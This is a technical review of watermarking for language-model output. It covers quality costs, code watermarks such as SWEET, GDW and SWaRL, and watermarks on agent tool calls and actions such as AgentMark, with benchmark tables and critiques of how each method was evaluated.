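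DenMark's main advantage is that its watermark survives rewriting. On average, its detector caught 80% of reworded texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 44% for the best alternative. But generating text with DenMark is about twelve times slower than with the unmarked model, at 0.64 seconds per token instead of 0.05.

Better design can avoid some of the quality loss from green lists. Kim and colleagues found that DLM-KGW rewards the model for repeating a green pair of tokens, although the detector counts each pair only once. At the highest strength, 31% of responses contained repetitive loops, up from 19% without a watermark, and a judge model's rating fell from 9.1 to 8.2 out of 10. Their own scheme does not reward repeats. At the same strength, its responses were rated 9.3, and its detector caught 98% of them. It caused no significant loss of accuracy on code and question answering.

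### Do larger models lose less?

Ajith and colleagues found some evidence that larger models lose less of their ability under a watermark. With a green list, LLaMA 7B kept 92% of its lead over random guessing, and LLaMA 13B kept 94%. But on DROP, which asks for calculations with numbers from a text, the larger model did worse, keeping 81% compared with the smaller model's 86%. In Verma and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 models, the green list harmed safety less as model size increased, while Gumbel-max harmed it more.

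Rieff and colleagues' results also suggest that a large model won't necessarily keep its accuracy under a watermark. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B stayed stable on medical exams even with strong watermarks, but two medical models of the same size lost much of their accuracy under some schemes.

These are all open models, far behind the best systems of late 2026, and the largest losses mostly come from green lists or from settings that change the model's distribution. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many exam points Claude or ChatGPT loses. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) is closer to current practice. It tested SynthID-Text in its distribution-preserving setting on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and also compared two unmarked runs with different random seeds. The watermark changed average perplexity by 0.3%, while a new seed alone changed it by 1.5% on Llama.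 Correctness fell by a few points on one model and by too little to measure on the other.

For a frontier model with a correctly built watermark of this kind, the expected loss in exam score is zero. The remaining risk is that one key pushes many similar answers the same way. A company that sorts a million customer messages with one fixed prompt could end up with too many "urgent" labels, even if the share of "urgent" labels is right when averaged over keys. Setting the temperature to zero, if the software allows it, removes this risk.

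## Watermarks in generated code

A model has much less room to rephrase a program than a translation or an exam answer. A programming language's syntax determines most keywords and punctuation, and once the model has named a variable, it has to repeat that name exactly. One wrong token can stop a program from running and make it fail every test.

### Free and forced tokens

This short Python function averages the prices in a list:

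```python
def mean_price(items):
    # Average price of all items
    total = sum(item.price for item in items)
    count = len(items)
    return total / count
```

Suppose the user asked for a function called `mean_price` with an input called `items`. The model then has these choices:

| Part of the function | Choice |
|---|---|
| The comment | Any wording, or no comment |
| First use of `total`, `count` and `item` | Any sensible new name |
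| Lines 3 and 4 | Either order |
| Later uses of those three names | None |
| `price` | None, because the items already have a field with that name |
| `sum`, `len` and `/` | Almost none |
| `def`, `return`, brackets, colons and indentation | None |

Without the comment, the function has 28 names, keywords, operators and punctuation marks. Only three of them could reasonably have been different, because the order of lines 3 and 4 depends on which new name the model writes first.

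A watermark that changes any of the other 25 can easily break the function. If the last line reads `sum / count`, Python stops with an error. If it reads `total // count`, the function runs but rounds the average down. A test with prices of 2 and 4 would still pass.

The three open choices carry little signal. If each has 2 bits of entropy, the code has 6 bits in total, just short of the 6.6 bits that a distribution-preserving watermark needs for full detection at 1% false positives. The comment could easily add more than that, but developers often delete or rewrite comments.

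### Marking only the uncertain tokens

In *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues were the first to measure how badly a green list works on code. In one example, the correct word after "return" is "sum", but "sum" is red and "mean" is green, so the model writes "mean" and the program fails.

SWEET calculates the entropy of each token choice before applying the green list. It gives green tokens the usual bonus only when the entropy is above a cut-off, and otherwise leaves the model's choice unchanged. The detector skips the same low-entropy tokens when it counts green tokens.

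Skipping forced tokens makes the code safer and easier to detect. Suppose a function has 60 tokens, of which 40 are forced, and half the vocabulary is green. The bonus makes 16 of the 20 open tokens green, while 20 of the 40 forced ones are green by chance. Counting all 60 gives 36 green tokens and a z-score of 1.5. Counting only the open ones gives 16 out of 20 and a z-score of 2.7. A detector with 1% false positives needs a z-score of about 2.3, so it would flag the function only if it skipped the forced tokens.

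The detector has to run a language model over the code, ideally with the original prompt, to identify which tokens to skip. A teacher or employer rarely has that prompt. Lee and colleagues tried generic openings instead, such as an empty function header. Detection got worse but was still better than with the green list. A smaller model from the same family worked almost as well as the original.

They tested both schemes on StarCoder, an open model for code. The benchmarks included HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short Python problems, and DS-1000, which covers data science. For each scheme, they reported the setting with the highest pass@1 among those that reached an AUROC of 0.9. They measured detection rates with at most 5% false positives.

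| Benchmark | Unmarked pass@1 | Green list: pass@1 | Green list: detected | SWEET: pass@1 | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 65% | 32.6% | 84% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 72% | 33.2% | 55% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 79% | 18.8% | 65% |
| HumanEval in Java | 31.5% | 9.5% | 87% | 22.6% | 88% |

The comparison slightly overstates SWEET's advantage on MBPP and DS-1000, where its detector caught fewer programs than the green list's. But SWEET also did better when both schemes lowered pass@1 by about the same amount. With pass@1 at around 34% on MBPP, its detector caught 59% of marked programs, compared with 18% for the green list's.

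The researchers chose the best settings on the same problems they used for the results. They had 60 combinations to choose from for SWEET and 15 for the green list, so some of SWEET's lead over the green list could be luck. Luck can't explain all of it, because SWEET came out ahead at every entropy cut-off they tried.

SWEET still lost more than a quarter of the correct answers on DS-1000. Entropy can be high even when only one choice is correct. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to two functions in a data library when only one gives the right result. The same weakness made SWEET the worst scheme in the tests on copied facts.

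### Does the signal come from the code?

Chatbots often explain the code they write, and the explanation is ordinary, high-entropy prose. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this prose affects detection on HumanEval, using DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small open model. SWEET's detector caught 87% of complete responses but only 16% when given the code alone. The rate for EWD, whose detector gives more weight to uncertain tokens, fell from 87% to 21%.

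Developers paste the function into a file and leave the explanation in the chat, so the lower figures, for code alone, are the ones that apply to a code repository. A detection rate for "generated code" means little unless the researchers removed the prose before running the detector.

Lin and colleagues' own scheme, Code Acrostic, marks only tokens that come right after a token on a fixed list. The list, compiled from a separate body of text, contains tokens that many different tokens can follow. The detector works without a language model, and it detected 35% of programs from the code alone, without their explanations. Pass@1 was 51.2%, compared with 53.0% without a watermark, a difference of three problems out of 164. With a stronger bonus, detection rose to 59% but pass@1 fell to 37.8%.

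### Marks that keep the model's probabilities

A distribution-preserving watermark should leave pass@1 unchanged, and the measurements on code support this. In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran SynthID-Text on two open models and four benchmarks in Python and JavaScript. Pass@1 changed by 0.14 percentage points on average.

Detection depended heavily on temperature. The average AUROC was 0.91 at a temperature of 1.25 and 0.56 at 0.25. If the scores of marked and unmarked programs followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector, at a 1% false positive rate, would catch about 33% of marked programs at the higher temperature and 2% at the lower one, compared with 1% for flagging programs at random.

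Raising the temperature makes watermarked code easier to detect, but fewer of the programs work. Lee and colleagues also tested EXP-edit, another distribution-preserving scheme. At a temperature of 0.2, StarCoder solved 33.6% of HumanEval problems with this watermark and 33.4% without it, but the detector caught only 8.5% of marked programs at 5% false positives. At a temperature of 1, with no unlikely tokens removed, detection rose to 43%, while pass@1 fell to 19.3% with the watermark and 18.3% without it. The watermark did no measurable harm, but the extra randomness reduced the number of correct programs by almost half.

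Diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order, face a similar trade-off between code quality and detection. *TIDEmark* (2026) reports that one of its gentler watermarks kept HumanEval pass@1 at 79.3% on LLaDA 2.1, but the detector caught only 14.6% of marked programs at a 5% false positive rate. On the older LLaDA-Instruct, a stronger scheme called dgMARK reached 81.1% detection with a pass@1 of 22.0%, while a gentler one reached 23.8% detection with a pass@1 of 30.5%.

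Even short programs can be written in enough ways to carry a good watermark if a provider pays to generate many candidates. *Disappearing Ink* includes an experiment in which a model wrote up to 500 JavaScript programs for each HumanEval problem. Software discarded the programs that failed the tests and kept the one with the highest number of marked five-token sequences. This produced a correct program for 158 of the 164 problems. Detection had an AUROC of 0.97 and identified 88% of the programs at a 5% significance level. However, 500 attempts at every request would be too expensive for any provider, and most users don't supply a complete set of tests.

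### Using the grammar

Entropy doesn't tell the software what a token does in a program. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, add that information with a scheme called GDW, for "grammar-driven watermark". It combines three checks at each step:

1. The previous token and the key divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, as in an ordinary green list.
2. A parser reads the code so far and works out which tokens the language's grammar allows next. The letters "return", for instance, may be a complete keyword or the start of a name such as `return_value`, so the parser allows for both.
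3. The software looks up whether each token is part of the program's structure, such as a keyword, operator or bracket, or part of its content, such as a name or a number.

A green token that the grammar allows gets a bonus of δ if it is structural and 2δ if it is content. A green token that the grammar rules out gets no bonus, so the watermark never makes a syntax error more likely, although the model can still make one on its own.

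The detector uses the same weights. If gᵢ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and rᵢ is 2 for content and 1 for structure, it computes

z = Σ rᵢ(gᵢ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ rᵢ²)

A green variable name therefore counts twice as much as a green bracket. This weighting makes sense on average, because Yu and colleagues found that content tokens have more entropy in every benchmark they measured.

However, the model can choose a variable name freely only when it first introduces the variable. In the last line of the price function, `count / total` is as grammatical as the correct `total / count`. Suppose the model gives `total` a 99% probability and `count` 1%. If `total` is red and `count` is green, an ordinary green list with δ = 2 raises the chance of the wrong name to 7%. GDW doubles the bonus to 4, which raises the chance to 36%. GDW can reach the same detection rate with a smaller δ,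 but checking grammar alone doesn't prevent errors in names that the program has already fixed. Adding an entropy cut-off like SWEET's would be an obvious next step.

### What AUTC measures

Yu and colleagues introduced the Area Under the Trade-off Curve (AUTC) to compare schemes. They run each scheme at many strengths and plot its F1 detection score against pass@1. F1 combines the share of marked programs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AUTC is the average height of the plotted curve over the pass@1 range that all the compared schemes cover. A higher AUTC is better, and the maximum is 1.

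The table shows AUTC on HumanEval problems in three languages, along with the slowdown on another benchmark, all for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with ordinary sampling.

| Scheme | Python | Java | Go | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.745 | 0.768 | 0.911 | 4.5% |
| SWEET | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.842 | 4.9% |
| EWD | 0.771 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 4.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.725 | 21.5% |
| GDW | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.951 | 14.3% |

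GDW had the highest AUTC in every test, including those on other models, but its lead was sometimes small. When the software searched for the most probable program instead of sampling, GDW scored 0.847 on the Python problems and the plain green list scored 0.832. Both additions helped in a test on StarCoder2-3B, where GDW's AUTC fell from 0.860 to 0.817 without the grammar check and to 0.800 without the distinction between structure and content.

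The SynthID-Text figures come from a setting that uses five candidates per match and changes the model's probabilities, so they don't apply to Gemini or Claude.

AUTC is a poor guide to which scheme a provider should use. For the Python results above, it averages over pass@1 values from 7.9% to 39.0%, giving equal weight to both ends of the range. No company would sell a coding model whose success rate had been cut from 39% to 8% by a watermark. Only about an eighth of the range, from 35.1% to 39.0%, is within a tenth of the top value. Yu and colleagues give pass@1 and F1 only as curves, so readers can't look up the exact detection rate at a small loss of correctness.

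The AUTC scale is also narrower than it seems, since none of the values in the paper is below 0.666. If half the programs are marked, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of two thirds, while a detector that guesses at random with 1% false positives would have an F1 of about 0.02. Yu and colleagues say they fixed false positives at 1%, but the results look as if the software used the threshold that gave the best F1. If so, a scheme with an AUTC of 0.67 has no detectable watermark, and the figures don't show how well any scheme works when false positives are rare.

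### Training a model to write detectable code

*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to write in a recognisable way, rather than altering its word-by-word choices. The model writes up to four programs for each training problem. Each program's score depends 60% on the share of unit tests it passes and 40% on how confidently a detector, a second neural network, attributes it to the model. Training then makes the better-scoring programs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers also periodically retrain the detector on the model's latest output.

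The table compares SWaRL with other schemes on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder at a temperature of 0.2. Each cell gives pass@1, followed by the AUROC. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have the same kinds of problems as HumanEval and MBPP, but with more thorough tests.

| Scheme | HumanEval | MBPP | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 55.2% | 52.5% | 48.8% | 65.3% |
| EXP-edit | 55.0%, 0.486 | 52.1%, 0.598 | 48.6%, 0.508 | 65.4%, 0.575 |
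| Green list | 30.8%, 0.771 | 25.5%, 0.890 | 27.2%, 0.799 | 31.9%, 0.825 |
| SWEET | 42.0%, 0.798 | 35.5%, 0.898 | 37.8%, 0.765 | 42.8%, 0.841 |
| SWaRL | 58.2%, 0.725 | 53.4%, 0.908 | 52.4%, 0.705 | 66.2%, 0.772 |

SWaRL's model solved more problems than the unmarked one on all four benchmarks. Extra training, rather than the watermark, can explain this gain, because SWaRL rewarded its model for passing tests and the unmarked model had no such training. Isolating the watermark's effect would require a second model trained with the same test rewards but no detector. If that model scored 62% on HumanEval, for instance, the watermark would have lowered the score by about four points. The paper's results can't rule out such a loss.

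Detection is also weaker than it looks from the AUROC figures. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUROC of 0.725 would catch about 7% of marked programs at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.908 would catch about a third.

SWaRL's detector detects a learned style and has no secret key, so, like any classifier, it can't guarantee a limit on false alarms. A programmer who writes like the model could be flagged repeatedly. Another company's model could also pick up the style by training on the marked output. SWaRL adds almost no delay when the model writes code, but replacing a leaked mark would require more training.

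The table also shows that SWEET's loss varies between papers. It lost 13 points on HumanEval in Javidnia and colleagues' tests and less than one point in Lee and colleagues' tests. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it solved three more problems than the unmarked model. Javidnia and colleagues used one fixed setting with a strong bonus, while Lee and colleagues picked the best setting for each benchmark. The models also differed. A scheme's loss in one paper is therefore a poor guide to its loss on a different model or at another strength.

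### Rewriting the finished program

Another approach adds the watermark after the model has written the program. Software parses the code into a syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit together, and then makes changes that should not affect the result, such as renaming a variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The pattern of changes encodes a short message, such as a number identifying the model that wrote the code. This works even if the original program had no entropy, and it doesn't require access to the model.

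SrcMarker trains one neural network to choose the changes to the code and another to read the message back. RoSeMary does the same with a larger network and adds a cryptographic method for checking the mark without revealing how the mark works. RoCoMark, the newest of the three, trains against a language model that keeps rewriting the marked code to remove the message.

*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared all three rewriting methods with SWEET on HumanEval, MBPP, EvalPlus (which adds more tests) and APPS, a collection with many harder problems. The rewriting methods kept pass rates close to 100% on every benchmark, and RoCoMark reached 99.8% on MBPP. SWEET's pass rates were lower, especially on APPS.

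But the comparison is unfair to SWEET. The pass rate covers only problems that the unmarked program solved. A rewriting tool starts from that working program, while SWEET has the model write a new one, which could fail even without a watermark. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, a second unmarked run would fail on 40% of the problems that the first one solved. This effect is larger on hard problems, where success depends more on luck. It could account for part of SWEET's drop on APPS, and a second unmarked run would have measured how much.

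Rewriting will probably still break fewer programs than a green list, because its changes come from a fixed set. A provider can also rerun the tests afterwards and discard the mark if any fail.

The messages in this comparison had only four bits. Unmarked code has about a 6% chance of matching a given four-bit message by luck, which is far too high to support an accusation of cheating. Lowering that chance below 1% takes at least seven bits, and longer messages are harder to recover. With eight bits, RoCoMark recovered 91% of individual bits on MBPP, RoSeMary 82% and SrcMarker 78%. If errors were independent, RoCoMark would recover all eight bits in about 48% of programs, RoSeMary in 20% and SrcMarker in 14%.

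*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a way to hide a 24-bit message in a Python file without training a network. The software encodes the message in the style of each variable name (`num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`) and in the choice between equivalent expressions, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, from eight such pairs. A key determines which part of the message each choice carries, and most bits appear more than once in longer files. In a small function that checks for prime numbers, `num_val <= 1` becomes `1 >= NumVal`, and `num_val % i == 0` becomes `0 == NumVal % i`.

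The detector read the full message correctly from all 1,750 test files and raised no false alarms. In theory, unmarked code would match a given message by chance about once in 17 million tries. But a file needs enough places to hold the message, and the five-line price function would be far too short. Even the group with the shortest test files averaged about 42 lines.

All 1,750 files still parsed as valid Python after marking, but parsing is a weaker check than running them. Some of the eight pairs are equivalent only for certain kinds of data. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is harmless for whole numbers, but it changes the result of "Ann" + "Lee" from "AnnLee" to "LeeAnn". Changing `x = x + y` to `x += y` can alter a list that another part of the program also uses. The files would still parse in both cases. Choi and colleagues' software tries to identify operands that it can safely swap,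 but what a Python variable will contain often can't be determined until the program runs.

### Costs that tests miss

A watermarked program can pass every test and still be worse to work with. In an example from the RoCoMark paper, the original function has a list called `arr`, a length called `n` and a running total called `sum`. SrcMarker renames the list `SUPPLEMENT`, RoSeMary calls it `ATYPES`, and RoCoMark calls it `ENDPOINTS`. All three change `n` to `N` and `sum` to `SUM`. RoCoMark also changes the line that adds a number to the total from `sum += arr[i]` to `SUM = SUM + ENDPOINTS[I]`.

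The function still works, but a reader would look for endpoints and find none. Python programmers also usually reserve all-capital names for values that never change, so `SUM` is misleading for a total that changes on every pass through the loop. This example doesn't meet one of RoCoMark's design goals, which is to use natural-looking names.

Renaming a function's inputs can also break other code. Python lets a caller refer to an input by name, as in `mean_price(items=basket)`. If a watermark changes `items` to `ENDPOINTS`, that call fails. Benchmark tests would usually miss this because they tend to pass inputs by position. A safer tool would rename only variables that code outside the function can't refer to.

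In a shared project, developers review each change as a list of added and deleted lines. If an assistant fixes one line in a 300-line file and the watermarking tool rewrites 40 others, the reviewer has to read 41 changed lines to check one, and a real mistake is easier to miss. The project's history also becomes less useful, because it will list the assistant as the last author of lines it only reworded. Choi and colleagues' tool regenerates the whole file with a standard Python function that drops all comments, so a provider would have to put them back.

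Ordinary reformatting and renaming weaken many code watermarks. Many teams run software that enforces a common style, and reviewers ask for clearer names.

Green lists have a milder version of the readability problem. Lee and colleagues found that names grew from 26% to 63% of the marked tokens as they raised SWEET's entropy cut-off, so the bonus falls mostly on the words people rely on to understand the code. A distribution-preserving watermark would choose good and bad names as often as the unmarked model does. Researchers could measure these effects by giving developers marked and unmarked changes to review, then comparing how long they take and how many planted bugs they find.

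### Coding agents and commercial tools

Most of these experiments involve single functions, but many developers now use agents that read an existing project, edit several files and run the tests. Javidnia and colleagues call repository-level watermarking "unexplored". *Disappearing Ink* contains a small first test of an agent working in real repositories.

The experiment used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, solved 44% of them without a watermark. The agent then attempted the same tasks with a green-list watermark at 15 settings, and the detector was applied to the lines of code it added.

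| Setting | Tasks solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 44% | – |
| Second most detectable | 26% | 0.750 |
| Most detectable | 16% | 0.774 |
| Seven mildest, by tasks solved | More than 35% | 0.518–0.682 |

With 50 tasks, the drop from 22 solved to 8 is too large to explain by chance, though the drop to 13 might be partly chance. The seven mild settings averaged an AUROC of 0.612, which would correspond to catching about 3% of marked changes at a 1% false positive rate. None of the 15 settings gave both good detection and a success rate close to the unmarked agent's.

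Watermarking may reduce an agent's performance more than a function-writing model's because an agent makes many decisions in a row. If the watermark also applied to the commands the agent used to search and edit files, one bad command could have caused a task to fail before the agent wrote any code. An experiment that marked only the final code would separate the effect of marking commands from the effect of marking code. The reported experiment used a green list, so it did not measure the correctness of agents with SynthID-Text or textGrain.

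Watermarks should be easier to detect in longer code. On ClassEval, where a model writes whole Python classes, human-written solutions average 352 tokens, compared with 57 on the three main benchmarks Lee and colleagues used. SWEET's AUROC on ClassEval was 0.980, and the model solved 13 of the 100 problems within five attempts, one fewer than without a watermark. A detector could also pool evidence from everything an agent has added to a repository. But if people wrote half of that code, the average signal per token would halve, and the detector would need about four times as much code for the same confidence.

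Companies have published little about how their watermarks work on code. Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no watermark then in use could reliably attribute code to the model that wrote it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added watermarks to Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic says only that code carries less watermarking than prose, and OpenAI has compared benchmark scores. Neither company appears to have published a detection rate for code.

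Both companies use distribution-preserving schemes, so the closest evidence is the SynthID-Text experiment on open models. In that experiment, pass@1 hardly changed, and detection at a low temperature was barely better than guessing. The companies could settle the question by reporting how often their detectors identify watermarked code of different lengths, with comments and explanations removed.

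## Watermarks in tool calls and agent actions

Coding agents use tool calls to search files and run tests, and other agents use them to send emails, book flights or make payments. A program usually carries out a tool call before anyone reads it. A provider can watermark the tokens of the call, as it would in an essay, or it can watermark the agent's choice of action.

### What a tool call leaves open

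Suppose a company's agent has to remind a customer about a bill. It might write this call in JSON, a common format for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "send_reminder",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "40271836",
    "due_date": "2026-12-18",
    "body": "Hello Ms Ortega, just a reminder that your payment is due on 18 December."
  }
}
```

Apart from the layout, the call has 166 characters:

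| Part of the call | Characters | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, punctuation and field names | 62 | The schema, which describes the format the tool accepts |
| `send_reminder` | 13 | The agent's choice of tool |
| Account number, due date, and the name and date in the email | 35 | The task |
| The rest of the email | 56 | The model's choice of wording |

A token watermark can use little except the wording of the email, which is about a third of the call. Many calls contain less usable text, such as a request for an account balance, which needs only a tool name and an account number. The email is also the only part that reaches the customer, so nobody outside the company could test the rest of the call for a watermark.

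### Valid calls with wrong values

Many providers protect the format of tool calls with constrained decoding. Before the model samples each token, software checks which tokens the schema allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. A watermark then can't drop a bracket, misspell `due_date` or put a word where the schema requires a number.

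Constrained decoding does almost nothing to keep the account number correct. If the schema requires eight digits, 100 million different numbers fit, and only one is right. A due date of 19 December also fits the schema when the correct date is 18 December.

Suppose an account number in a tool call takes three tokens, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%. Without a watermark, the number is wrong about 3% of the time. A green list with δ = 2 raises the average error per token to 2.3%, so the number is wrong nearly 7% of the time, and the incorrect calls all have the right format. International bank account numbers include check digits that expose most typing mistakes, and a tool can reject an account that doesn't exist, but neither check catches a wrong number that belongs to another customer.

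A tournament like SynthID-Text's preserves the model's probabilities only if the software removes the tokens the schema forbids before running the tournament. If it removes them afterward, the rescaling shifts the probabilities slightly. With Gumbel-max, the order makes no difference as long as the software picks the winner from the allowed tokens.

### Evidence on tool calls

No published study appears to have counted how many tool calls are valid, and how many have the right values, with a token watermark on and off. *Watermarks Without Verification* notes that nearly all the evidence on quality concerns prose.

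In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran SynthID-Text with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 149 tool-use tasks and detected the watermark in 96.6% of the agent's final texts. They say the agent performed as well as it did without the watermark but give no success rates. They call the watermark distribution-preserving in the main text, but in the appendix they list a setting that changes the model's probabilities.

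Mistral's agent benchmarks and the green-list test on a coding agent evaluate whole tasks, so they don't show how many individual tool calls went wrong. Both results are consistent with what we would expect from the mechanisms.

Even a distribution-preserving watermark can make an agent repeat an error in a tool call. The few tokens before an account number are nearly always the same JSON, so plain Gumbel-max uses the same random numbers in every such call. If the key favours a wrong group of digits, an agent that retries after an error message may write the same wrong digits. A provider can avoid this by using ordinary random numbers for the arguments, which barely weakens the watermark signal.

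### Small errors in long runs

An agent may make dozens of calls to finish one job. If a watermark makes an extra 0.5% of calls fail, and failures are independent, about 22% of 50-call runs (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) will have at least one extra failure. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Extra failures per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
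| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

A failed call doesn't always ruin a run, because the tool often returns an error message and the agent can correct the call. If the agent recovers from four failures in five, an extra failure rate of 0.5% per call falls to 0.1%, which affects only about 5% of 50-call runs. But a valid call with a wrong account number produces no error message, so the agent carries on as if the call had worked.

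Small tests would miss a change of this size. Researchers would need about 14,000 calls with the watermark and 14,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%. A correctly built distribution-preserving watermark should add no failures on average, so the table mainly applies to green lists and faulty software.

### Marking the choice of action

Token watermarks are also hard to check in agents, because outsiders rarely see the tokens. If a model writes that Alice bookmarked a post and tagged it as travel inspiration, the website records only a bookmark and a tag. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park et al., 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 83% of which showed only the agent's actions and hid its reasoning. A behavioural watermark therefore puts the signal in the agent's choice of actions.

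Agent Guide, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, works like a green list for actions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Guide*, tested it on simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download posts. In each round:

1. The model gives a probability for each of the six actions.
2. The key and the round number select a group of favoured actions.
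3. The software multiplies the probabilities of the favoured actions by at least 1.5, then rescales all six so that they add up to 1.
4. The software draws an action, and the model fills in the details, such as the text of a comment.

The detector counts how often the agent took a favoured action and computes a z-score. The researchers simulated six personalities, such as "active and calm", with two runs of 50 rounds each. The marked runs scored between 3.96 and 4.81 and the unmarked ones between 0 and 1.41, so a threshold of 2 separated the two groups.

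Those scores mean the marked agents took a favoured action in 39 to 42 of the 50 rounds, when chance would give 25. The minimum bonus of 1.5 would have given only about 30, which is below the threshold, so the bonus in these tests must have been much larger, enough to multiply the odds of a favoured action by about 3.5 to 5. All 12 unmarked runs also scored zero or higher, although chance should put nearly half of them below zero. This suggests that unmarked agents chose the favoured actions slightly more often than chance, which would make false positives more common than the formula predicts.

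The paper doesn't measure task success. It matters little whether a simulated social media user likes a post or bookmarks it, but a customer service agent's choice between refunding an order and cancelling it matters a great deal.

### AgentMark

AgentMark, which the same group released in January 2026, avoids this bias. It also prompts the model for a list of probabilities, but draws from the list without changing the odds.

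Suppose the model gives four tools probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The software treats this as a mixture of two simpler draws. It picks the most likely tool with probability 0.6, and otherwise, with probability 0.4, picks one of the four tools with equal odds. The most likely tool's total probability is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and each of the others gets 0.1, which are the model's original probabilities.

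The key decides which of the two draws applies. If it is the equal draw, the software picks the tool with two bits of a hidden message, such as the agent's identification number, after scrambling them with the key. A verifier who can reconstruct the step can read those two bits back from the agent's choice. In general, the software sorts the actions from most to least likely and draws from the top k with a probability of

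k(pₖ − pₖ₊₁)

where pₖ is the probability of the k-th action, and the value after the last one is zero.

Logs often have gaps, so AgentMark spreads each bit of the message across multiple steps. Each hidden bit records whether a subset of the message's bits, chosen with a key, has an odd or even sum. The verifier can then use any large enough set of surviving steps as a system of equations and solve for the whole message.

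The researchers tested AgentMark in two environments with clear success criteria. ALFWorld is a text game in which an agent does household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it away. ToolBench contains requests that an agent must fulfil using real web services. The table shows success rates for the DeepSeek-Chat model. "Biased choice" is a version of Agent Guide that favours half of the actions by adding 2 to their scores.

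| Tasks | Unmarked | Biased choice | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |

The 10.7-point loss from biased choice on the standard tasks is probably too high. The simple average of the paper's results for the six task types falls only from 91.0% to 87.8%. No single weighting of the six types can produce both of the paper's overall averages, so either the biased runs had a harder mix of tasks or the figure contains a mistake. Most of the loss was in tasks with two objects, where success fell from 78.5% to 60.6%.

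The differences in success rate that AgentMark reports are within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for ALFWorld and 6 for ToolBench. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 70.6% to 67.8% on the standard ALFWorld tasks and rose by about a point or less on the other two sets. These results fit the theory but can't rule out a loss of 2 or 3 points.

### Does AgentMark preserve performance?

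The comparison has a more serious limitation. The "unmarked" agent in the table also had to write a list of probabilities before each action, which an ordinary agent doesn't do. An appendix gives success rates for an ordinary agent:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | With probability list, unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard | 83.1% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| ToolBench | 59.6% | 59.9% |

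On the standard household jobs, asking for the list raised success by 6.4 points, far more than any effect of the watermark. Huang and colleagues suggest that the list makes the model consider its options more carefully. The ordinary agent also always took its first choice instead of drawing at random, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the list changes how the agent behaves, although the paper's main text reports no material difference in success.

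The list also uses extra tokens. On ToolBench, the prompt requires the agent to write a probability and a full set of arguments for every available tool, including those it won't use. AgentMark appears to add almost no overhead in the paper because the baseline agent already writes the same list.

The probabilities a model states may also not match its real preferences. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) obtained action probabilities both by prompting the model to state them and by reading the probabilities it assigned to each option. The entropies from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.13. AgentMark preserves only the stated probabilities. If a model writes 0.9 for the right tool and 0.1 for a wrong one, AgentMark picks the wrong one a tenth of the time, even if an ordinary agent would almost never do so.

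*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by another group, found that AgentMark reduced the overall share of responses that fulfilled the request from 64% to 55%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 100 tool-use tasks in each of three subject areas, with a larger model as judge. The share fell from 62% to 56% for data tasks, from 60% to 50% for business tasks and from 71% to 59% for social tasks.

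Zou and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, and a model this small may estimate probabilities poorly. Their unmarked agent also seems not to have chosen from a list of actions, so the loss probably includes the effects of making the list and drawing from it, which a company adopting AgentMark would also have to accept. The claim that AgentMark preserves performance therefore holds for agents that already choose actions from a stated list. For other agents, performance could rise or fall, and a company would need to test its own.

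### Using the agent's history

Agent Guide selects its favoured actions by round number, so a missing log entry can ruin detection. If someone deletes the fifth of 50 actions, every later action moves up one place, and the detector checks those 45 actions against the wrong groups.

SeqWM, a scheme An and colleagues released in May 2026, replaces the round number with the agent's last three actions. The key and those three actions select eight overlapping groups of favoured actions. The software multiplies an action's probability by e^(2s/8), where s is the number of groups that contain it. The factor is 7.4 for an action in all eight groups and 2.7 for an action in four.

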